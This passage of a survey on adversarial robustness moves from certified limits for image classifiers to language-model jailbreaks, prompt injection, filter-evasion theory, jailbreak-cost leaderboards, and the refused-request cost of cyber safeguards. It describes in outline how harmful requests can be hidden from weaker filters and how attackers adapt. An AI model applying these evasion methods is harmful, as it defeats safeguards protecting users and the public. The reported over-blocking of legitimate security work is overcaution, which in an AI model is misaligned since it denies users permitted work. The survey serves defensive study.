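A different kind of noise would not help much. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that for smoothing to guarantee a fixed l-infinity radius for every base classifier, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to *d* for at least 99% of the values. The noise has to hide the attacker's change, or some base classifier could detect it and switch its answer. For example, if an attacker raises every value by ε, the average value also rises by ε. Independent noise of standard deviation *s* moves that average by only about *s*/√*d*, so *s* has to be around ε√*d* to hide the change. Blum and colleagues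 conclude that using normal noise and dividing the l2 radius by √*d* is close to the best that smoothing can do.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give an explicit limit for symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently for each value. If the top class has probability *p* and the runner-up has the rest, the l-infinity radius can be at most

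$$\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2d}}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{1-p}}.$$

For *s* = 0.5, *p* = 0.99 and 150,528 values, this is about 2.3/255. Normal noise achieves 0.8/255, so other independent noise with the same variance could at most triple that.

Blum and colleagues add that in large enough images the required noise will swamp the useful information. This is true of fine detail, but not necessarily of coarse shapes. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing. Averaging each 7 × 7 block of an ImageNet input gives an image the size of those in CIFAR-10 and reduces noise of 5.2 to about 0.75. Smoothing could therefore still certify 8/255 on ImageNet if the classifier could recognize the 1,000 classes in tiny, very noisy images, which is a severe limitation but a less absolute one than the theorem suggests.

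The barrier applies only to methods that assume nothing about the base classifier. Interval bounds and Lipschitz constants use the network's parameters, so the theorems do not limit them.

### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

The accuracy lost by requiring a proof depends on the norm. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) lists accuracies under attack for several limits, some of which match those of published certificates. On ImageNet with an l2 limit of 0.5, an adversarially trained network kept 54% accuracy under attack. Cohen and colleagues certified 49%, but on only 500 images, so sampling error could account for most of the gap. This limit also allows only a very weak attack, since spreading the change evenly would alter each value by only 0.3/255.

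The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy measured under attack is much wider for l-infinity perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, Tramèr gives 39% for a certified classifier from 2020 and about 79% for the best adversarially trained one. At 8/255, the same certified method reached 33%, while the highest accuracy measured under attack has since risen to 75.28%. Better attacks could close some of this gap by lowering the measured accuracy. Most of it probably reflects weak proofs and the accuracy lost when training models for them, since adversarial training has held up well for years.

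Recent work still accepts a large loss of clean accuracy at 8/255. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares methods that train CIFAR-10 networks with interval bounds. It considers only networks with at least 40% clean and 25% certified accuracy at 8/255, or 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy at 2/255. These minimums are not results, but they suggest that such networks do not come close to the 93.6% clean accuracy of the most robust adversarially trained model. At 8/255, plain interval training does best when the developer prioritizes clean accuracy, and newer variants do best when certified accuracy has priority.

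Progress on l2 certificates has come from scale. Earlier Lipschitz networks mostly had at most 32 million parameters and gained little from more. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters for ImageNet. They kept the weight matrices orthogonal, so that the layers preserve lengths, and replaced convolutions with shifts of the image. They proved that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, the only convolutions that preserve lengths are shifts, with or without a sign flip. Certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1 improved by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks and was still rising with model size.

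Bubeck and Sellke argue that smooth networks need many more parameters. Certificates based on a network's Lipschitz bound need no repeated sampling, so they avoid the main computational burden of running randomized smoothing. However, an l2 radius of 1 on an input with 150,528 values guarantees an l-infinity radius of only about 0.7/255.

### Abstaining and detecting

A classifier that can't answer correctly under attack might at least recognize the attack and decline to answer. Early results were poor, even though this seems like an easier task. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors, many of which failed even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use.

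Tramèr proves that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. Suppose a detector is robust at 8/255 on a photograph of a dog. It labels the original "dog", and it either rejects every image within 8/255 or labels it "dog" too. We can use it to build a classifier that is robust at 4/255:

1. Run the detector on the image, which an attacker may have changed by up to 4/255. If it gives a label, return that label.
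2. If it rejects the image, search everything within 4/255 of that image for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that one.

The search always succeeds, because the original photograph is within range. Any image it finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, so its label must be "dog". The argument works for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality.

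Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector's claimed accuracy was 75% at an l2 limit of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at a limit of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the developers had not tested their detectors against adaptive attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the 14.

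The reduction puts no limit on computation. Step 2 searches a space of thousands of dimensions for an image that a neural network accepts, which nobody can do reliably in practice. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast robust classifier does, and theorems showing that robust learning is computationally hard do not carry over to detection. Tramèr argues that this gap matters little, because robustness seems to be limited by data rather than computing power, and the reduction needs no extra training data. The evidence that data is the limit is suggestive at best. Bartoldson and colleagues gained robustness with more compute, but they also added hundreds of millions of artificial images, so their results do not separate the effect of compute from that of data.

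Even if Tramèr is right, the factor of two is useful. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in his comparison kept 79% accuracy at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, so halving the perturbation can prevent many errors. He also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at 4/255 can be turned into a detector robust at 8/255 by rejecting any input within 4/255 of an image that the classifier labels differently. With a certified classifier, a developer can approximate this detector with little computation by rejecting every input that has no certificate. But this also rejects unaltered images that have no certificate, so a classifier with 39% certified accuracy becomes a detector that answers correctly on only 39% of unaltered images.

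Tramèr's definition counts rejecting an attacked image as a success for the defense, which is reasonable only if rejection does little harm. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can force a smoothed classifier to abstain by changing an image until the vote is almost tied. If a mail filter passes doubtful messages to a person, handling the extra abstentions takes some staff time, but a vehicle that has to act on its camera images may have no safe way to abstain.

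## Limits in language models and agents

Certificates and adversarial training both depend on a stated perturbation set, and researchers have not agreed on one for language models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compare this to whack-a-mole, in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones.

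Graders that check replies for harm can also be wrong. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model described in general terms how people plagiarize academic work. The automatic grader counted this as help with misconduct, but the researchers found nothing illegal in the reply.

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending emails or running code. Its errors can therefore be harmful actions, such as forwarding a private file to a stranger. It also reads emails and web pages written by strangers, and this text reaches the model through the same channel as its user's instructions.

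There are three arguments that some weakness will always remain. They concern the model itself, the filters around it, and the mixing of instructions with data.

### A prompt for every remaining behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if safety training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it out. They treat a language model as a probability distribution over text and write it as a mixture of two others:

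$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Here *P*₋ behaves badly, *P*₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything.

A prompt changes these weights, because the model continues a text in whatever way best fits what came before. A sentence that *P*₋ is more likely to produce than *P*₊ counts as evidence for *P*₋. Suppose each such sentence adds at least β to the logarithm of the odds, on average. After *n* sentences, the odds in favour of the bad component have grown from about α to about αe^(β*n*), which eventually becomes large however small α is. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

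$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences can make the model behave almost as badly as *P*₋, where ε is the remaining difference on a scale from −1 to 1.

For the Llama family of models, they estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and that β is between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 20, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives an attacker's prompt of 2.4 sentences. Further training that made α a thousand times smaller would raise this to 3.1. Generating 1,000 replies and returning the best-behaved one would have the same effect. A protective instruction placed before every conversation does more, because the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the instruction's length.

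The theorem rests on three premises:

1. The bad component has some weight.
2. It stays bad after every possible prompt.
3. Each further sentence keeps adding evidence for it.

The first premise is easy to accept for a model trained on text from the internet. The second is the weakest, and it requires much more than a non-zero probability of bad behaviour. If a model writes a harmful sentence 1% of the time, at random and regardless of what it has just read, no prompt can raise that rate. The probability that it writes ten harmful sentences in a row is 10⁻²⁰, and for a hundred in a row it is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The model therefore contains no persistently bad component with a fixed weight, and the theorem does not apply. A real model does respond to what it reads, but if it tends to recover after a bad sentence, the premise may fail for it too.

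Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a small model from 2023. They could not extract its bad component, so they trained a copy to behave badly as a stand-in. The original model began behaving like the copy after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted, and a protective instruction delayed this by about one sentence. The premises therefore seem to hold approximately for that model. But the tests covered traits such as disagreeableness, and a model can become rude without giving useful help with a weapon.

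### Filters weaker than the model

The theorem by Wolf and colleagues covers a model on its own, but developers usually add filters. A prompt filter screens requests before they reach the model, and an output filter screens the replies. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can work.

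The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that takes little time to lock but a long time to open. In the standard version, opening it means repeatedly squaring a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers do not help. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to compute the final result quickly.

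Ball and colleagues show how to hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not, so that no filter that fast can distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. Any test that could distinguish them would reveal something about the puzzle's contents too quickly, contradicting the assumption that such puzzles are secure. The filter must therefore let the harmful prompt through or block innocent prompts as well.

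The cryptographic assumption is standard. Ball and colleagues also defend the premise that the filter is weaker than the model. A filter as capable as the model would take about as much compute to run, and its developer would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

The weakest premise concerns the model. Ball and colleagues prove only that a vulnerable model exists, and the one in their proof is built to open hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. They concede that this is contrived, but reply that flaws that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The comparison is loose, because the Ethereum flaw was in contracts people already used, while Ball and colleagues had to construct a vulnerable model. The attack defeats much stronger filters in their other versions of the theorem, where the attacker and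 the model share a secret or the model has a public key. Someone who had tampered with a model's training might be able to arrange either condition, as in a backdoor attack.

A developer can also avoid the theorem by looking inside the model, because the proof covers only filters with black-box access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer. By that point the model has already interpreted the request. The theorem remains more relevant to an outside company that filters a model it can't inspect.

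Output filters have the advantage that they can check the reply itself. Ball and colleagues prove that these filters can fail too, even when they are more powerful than the model, but only for harm that neither the filter nor the model can recognize directly. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly leaving out certain customers. They accept that an output filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to recognize, as in plain instructions for making a bomb.

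### Instructions and data in one channel

The third argument, an engineering judgement about prompt injection, comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web page reaches a database and runs as a command. Programmers now prevent it with parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

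David C argues that nothing equivalent exists for language models:

1. Preventing SQL injection works because a database handles commands and data in different ways.
2. A language model handles all text in the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it.
3. Training a model to ignore instructions in data, or marking which text is data, only adds a distinction that the model does not enforce.
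4. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully removed.

The step from the third point to the fourth is the weakest, because a network can learn a distinction well even if nobody built it in. On OpenAI's test of known injections through connectors, which link a model to outside services, scores rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5. On a harder test involving web searches and calls to other software, they rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But both tests used known attacks, so new ones could lower the scores.

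The conclusion is still probably right, partly because the boundary depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks an agent to deal with their inbox wants it to follow some of the requests in the emails and ignore others. Labelling every email as data would not tell the agent which requests to follow. David C recommends that designers limit what the system can do, regardless of what the model reads, and avoid using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

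This argument proves less than the two theorems but describes deployed systems much better. None of the three establishes how much work an attack takes. A developer who can't remove a weakness may still be able to make it very hard to exploit.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether letting o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, write more of these steps made them harder to attack.

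In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker succeeded if the model gave a wrong answer the attacker had chosen, such as 42. Longer attacks worked more often, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model used more computation for reasoning. In another test, the model answered questions using web pages that contained planted instructions, and in most settings enough reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

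The models had no adversarial training for these tasks. Longer reasoning also tends to improve ordinary answers, so this defence avoids the loss of accuracy seen in robust image classifiers. However, it requires more computation and takes longer.

The gain was smaller against human attackers. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with no clear order among the three levels in between. When the researchers tried each successful prompt on the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

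One reason for the difference is that the arithmetic task had a clear rule. More reasoning helps a model apply a rule but can't settle what an ambiguous rule means. When an automated attacker sought help with various kinds of misuse, it succeeded within a few attempts however much the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grader, which counted as harmful some replies that did not clearly break the model's policy. They may be right, but policies on dangerous information are often ambiguous, so the arithmetic results are a poor guide to how much reasoning helps a model follow them.

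More reasoning can also be unproductive. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in a typical case. An attacker might therefore try to make a model reason unproductively or stop reasoning early. Developers can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that extra reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but made them less robust if the attacker could access the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust. If so, extra reasoning can supplement adversarial training but can't replace it.

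### What a jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, measures robustness as a price. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biological or cyber attacks. Its researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and wrote software to combine them. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance against each of four models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the results:

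| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The two models that held would cost at least 245 times as much to break as the cheapest one. FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. The results are strong evidence that developers can make models more robust against known attacks.

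Robustness in one domain doesn't guarantee it in another. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks* says that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for a narrow set of biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful ones, because companies had invested in defending against the biological requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found progress on certain kinds of request. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, although the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

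The institute has also broken one of the two models that FAR.AI did not break. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's article about OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released. Some took only hours to develop, and they kept working through long tasks. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks the institute reported.

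FAR.AI published its results on 29 July 2026, almost three weeks after OpenAI published the system card, so the fixes may partly explain why FAR.AI's search failed. But the institute had succeeded in every round, so it is doubtful that the last fixes removed every remaining vulnerability. OpenAI itself had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's $14,200.

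A fixed search measures resistance to the attacks it contains, as AutoAttack does for image classifiers. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, then probably fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations work. This result doesn't measure resistance to attacks built from other parts, or to an expert who studies one model's safeguards and adapts to them. FAR.AI calls its own result "not a certificate of safety", and it deliberately left some attacks out. The $14,200 is therefore a minimum price for one search method, and another method may find a jailbreak for less.

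The choice of search can even reverse a ranking. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes Cisco's tests of 15 models. When attackers could send only one message, they succeeded 64.9% of the time against Amazon's Nova Micro and 34.1% against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. When they could continue the conversation, they succeeded 30.9% of the time against Nova Micro and 88.3% against Grok. Turning on reasoning lowered Grok's multi-turn rate to 43.5%, which still leaves it easy to attack.

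### How often injections succeed

Prompt injection success rates vary about as widely. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from a public tracker run by the security company Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, its Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

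The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, generally did worse. A company that runs one on its own computers has to supply any safeguards the model lacks.

The best results are much better than the worst, but whether 2.3% is low enough depends on how many agents an attacker can reach. If the rate carried over to real use, someone who made 15 attempts against each of 10,000 agents would compromise about 230 of them. An attacker who puts instructions on a popular web page may reach many agents without choosing targets.

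Large competitions also suggest that low attack success rates are easier to achieve than zero. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, or about 3.4%. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a later prompt injection competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against every model.

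### The cost in refused requests

Safeguards that stop more attacks usually refuse more legitimate requests as well. Anthropic describes this cost in its 2026 account of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which it published when it made the model available again after a suspension. The safeguards include classifiers that sort requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
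|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw in code | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks as a precaution. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false positives to be more confident that the classifiers would catch harmful requests.

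Lowering a classifier's threshold to catch more harmful requests can block many more legitimate ones. In an invented example, a classifier gives each request a danger score. Legitimate security requests average 0, harmful ones average 3, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One request in a thousand is harmful. With a threshold of 1.5, the classifier misses 6.7% of harmful requests and blocks 6.7% of legitimate ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.67 cuts the misses to 1% but blocks 25% of legitimate requests. In a million requests, the lower threshold stops 57 more harmful ones and blocks about 184,000 more legitimate ones.

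The wider margin looks more worthwhile once attackers adapt. If they can reword harmful requests so that the scores fall by 1 on average, the first threshold misses 31% of them and the second misses 9%. With the wider margin, an attacker has to disguise a request more thoroughly, much as an attacker has to change an image more when it lies farther from the decision boundary.

A better classifier could refuse fewer plainly benign requests, but it would still block some legitimate work. Anthropic explains that high-risk work such as penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its systems, is legitimate or criminal depending on who does it and with what authorization. A hired tester and a criminal may send the same words, and a classifier that sees only those words must either help both or refuse both. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such requests until it can limit access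 to people it knows to be legitimate.

OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards also hinder harmless users. It lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model, which helps if that model can do the work.

These refusals also affect how to read a ranking of safeguards. No search would find a jailbreak for a model that refused every request, but the model would be useless. The price of a jailbreak is therefore a fair measure of a safeguard only when it is reported with the share of legitimate requests that the safeguard blocks.

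## From vulnerability to risk

Jailbreak prices and injection success rates measure how easily a system fails in a test. To decide what to fix first, a team also needs to know how often people will attack the deployed system and how much harm each successful attack will do.

An assistant that reads a company's email and can forward files is vulnerable if it sometimes obeys instructions planted in a message. The severity of this vulnerability is the harm a successful attack causes, such as the losses from a leaked contract. Exposure is how much input from possible attackers reaches the system. It is high here because anyone can email the company, and it would be low if the assistant read only messages from colleagues. Exploitability is how easy it is to build a working attack, given the skill, access and money required. Likelihood is how probable or frequent successful exploitation is in a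 given period, so it depends on exposure, exploitability and how many people want the files. Risk combines severity and likelihood for this assistant at this company.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed in a particular test. It's only one ingredient of likelihood, as the formula for expected loss shows:

$$\text{expected loss per year} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{loss per success}.$$

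A team that ranks vulnerabilities by attack success rate may fix the wrong one first. Suppose one attack on the assistant works 60% of the time but requires an employee's password, so people try it only five times a year. If each success costs $2,000, the expected annual loss is $6,000. Another attack works 0.1% of the time, but any stranger can send it. With 2 million attempts a year and a loss of $200 per success, the expected annual loss is $400,000.

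### Repeated attempts

If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000. Making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed still leaves a 63% chance over 10,000 attempts. A developer who tested the original system with 300 prompts would have about a three in four chance of seeing no failures.

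If an attacker wants instructions for a weapon, the first success may do nearly all the damage, so the probability of at least one success matters most. If each success takes over another person's agent, the losses add up, so the expected number of successes matters more.

Attempts are often not independent. A success rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt works once in a thousand tries, or that one prompt in a thousand always works and the rest never do. In the second case, sending the same randomly chosen prompt 10,000 times has only a 0.1% chance of success. But an attacker who tries different prompts will find a working one after about 1,000 attempts on average and can then reuse it, succeeding about 9,000 times in 10,000 attempts, compared with about 10 if the attempts were independent. Defenders also make attempts dependent when they ban an account after a few suspicious requests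 or block a prompt they have seen work.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with the differences between prompts. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If prompt *i* has elicitation probability *pᵢ*, the probability of at least one bad reply to *n* prompts is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

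Much of this risk often comes from a few very dangerous prompts, which a small test will probably miss. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. They found that its logarithm follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm by about the same factor. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. If that pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, they transform the ten highest probabilities in the test so that the power law becomes a straight line, then fit a line to them.

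To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely Claude models were to produce a particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to predict how likely the worst of 90,000 was to produce that sentence, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts of the probability of at least one bad reply were off by a factor of about 20 on average, even with 1,000 test prompts. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts, was off by a factor of about 300. Developers can therefore use the new forecasts as a warning of coming problems, but the forecasts are too rough to estimate expected loss precisely.

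The largest simulated deployments were a thousand times the size of the test, but real models answer billions of requests. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, which the study doesn't cover. Its method accounts for some prompts being more dangerous than others, but not for an attacker who finds a dangerous prompt and builds on it.

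### A weakness shared by nearly every model

Severity is hard to define when the weakness belongs to a training method rather than to one product. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, described such a weakness in March 2020 in note VU#425163. It warned that attackers can force a classifier trained by gradient descent, as nearly all neural networks are, to make arbitrary errors if they can influence its input. Known attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

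CERT/CC also gives a formal version, in which the change to the input can be smaller than "some arbitrary" limit. Read literally, this is too strong, because some networks trained by gradient descent are certified to resist any change below a certain size. The practical warning is still sound, because no known training method removes the weakness.

The note's examples of impact include a false transcription of a recording, a face recognition system fooled by printed glasses, and a Tesla that changed lanes because of stickers on a closed test road. Its severity score is listed as 0, and every component of the score is blank.

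In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues tried to fill in those components using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is scored on the reasonable worst case. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the note. An attacker could plausibly act over a network, automate the attack, and succeed without logging in or needing a user to do anything. The error could also spread beyond the classifier to the car it steers and cause a crash. These assumptions give a score of 10.0, the maximum.

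The researchers call this "probably not a reasonable" score and suspect that the problem lies with CVSS. Gradient descent has so many uses that nobody can say which worst case is reasonable. They expect the same problem with individual trained models, most of which would score above 9.0 because they have so many uses. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Attacks on ML Systems*, agree that risk frameworks built for company software and networks suit machine learning poorly.

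Giving nearly every model the same severity score, whether 0 or 10.0, doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. Such a score can't be used to rank the models, and it hides the difference between a network used to sort holiday photographs and the same network used in a car. A severity score for a shared weakness describes the most dangerous use the scorer can think of. To be useful, it has to refer to a particular system and what happens when that system makes an error.

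Spring and colleagues also asked whether the weakness should have an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, but left the question open. The catalogue's rules seemed to support an entry, although several CERT/CC analysts thought the weakness was more like a category, such as "buffer overflow", which covers many separate vulnerabilities. Nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody is responsible for repairing it. Models also differ in how much attacker-controlled input they receive. And many organizations require their staff to fix every catalogued vulnerability promptly, which is impossible for this weakness.

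Their second example shows the advantage of being specific over giving general advice about gradient descent. Other researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two popular object detectors. A site that uses one of these detectors to spot people could require uniforms, or switch to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool because the pattern would have to produce heat. The analysts who preferred a category seem to be right, because a team can rank the T-shirt attack against its other problems but can't usefully rank a weakness that all its models share.

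### Likelihood when attackers choose

Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can choose the weakest target and move to another when a defender reinforces it. In FAR.AI's tests, a universal jailbreak cost an estimated $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If xAI blocked every jailbreak on Grok, an attacker who could use either model would pay $278 instead of $58. Someone assessing Grok alone would conclude that the fix had removed the whole risk, even though most attackers could easily afford the extra $220.

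Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe two ways a risk estimate can change the behaviour it is meant to predict. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. If the attacker avoids the top two because they are probably well defended, and the bottom two because they are likely to fail, only the third is left. The attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead trusts the experts to know which attack works best, the attacker will choose whichever one they rank first. A public ranking of models by jailbreak price could have this second effect.

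Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 at one target, or to 200,000 at each of the two.

If the attacker knows only these odds, B is the obvious choice, and the defender should concentrate on B. The expected number of deaths is then 60,000, compared with 120,000 if the defender protects both targets. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and if it won't, the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Concentrating on B now leads to 180,000 expected deaths, compared with 144,000 for protecting both targets. Protecting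 both is now the better defence, even though the odds that the defender knows are the same.

Attackers of language models can usually do this kind of research easily, by trying a prompt and reading the reply. Real attacks may therefore succeed much more often than attacks in a developer's tests, because the attacker has already discarded the prompts that failed.

### The objection to multiplying

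The expected-loss formula resembles risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which US agencies used in setting priorities for protection against terrorism. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that the formula ignores correlations between them, that the resulting risks can't simply be added, and that the scores don't show how best to divide a defence budget.

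An invented example shows the effect of correlation. A company runs equal numbers of old and new agents. In a given year, an old agent has a 90% chance of being targeted, and an attack on it has a 90% chance of success. For a new agent, both figures are 10%. Both averages are 50%, so multiplying them gives a 25% chance of compromise. The true average is 41%, because attackers mostly target the agents that are easy to compromise. At a second company, both figures are 55% for every agent, so the chance of compromise is 30%. Multiplying the averages would wrongly rank the second company as being at greater risk than the first.

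When two attacks lead to the same loss, their risks can't simply be added, and separate scores don't show the effect of blocking both. For example, if two jailbreaks reveal the same dangerous instructions, blocking one may achieve nothing, but blocking both removes the loss.

In Cox's alternative, a two-level model, the defenders work out the attacker's best response to each defence they could afford, then choose the defence that leaves them best off after that response. This accounts for attackers who adapt to the defence, but it requires the defenders to know what the attacker wants and can do.

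Supporters of the formula accepted part of the criticism. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, recognize that terrorists may adapt to defences and suggest adding methods from game theory, but still consider expected consequences a useful first indicator. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) calls risk as a function of the three terms a "philosophically suitable framework". But it warns that a thinking adversary makes the terms depend on one another, and that threat is hard to express as a simple probability.

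Ezell replied to Brown and Cox that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answer that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample disproves a general claim. Their logic is right, but it proves only that the product sometimes ranks risks wrongly, and a rough formula could still be better than none. Brown and Cox respond that nobody has shown this one to be better than random guessing. That is a fair challenge to its supporters, but it isn't evidence that the formula does worse than guessing.

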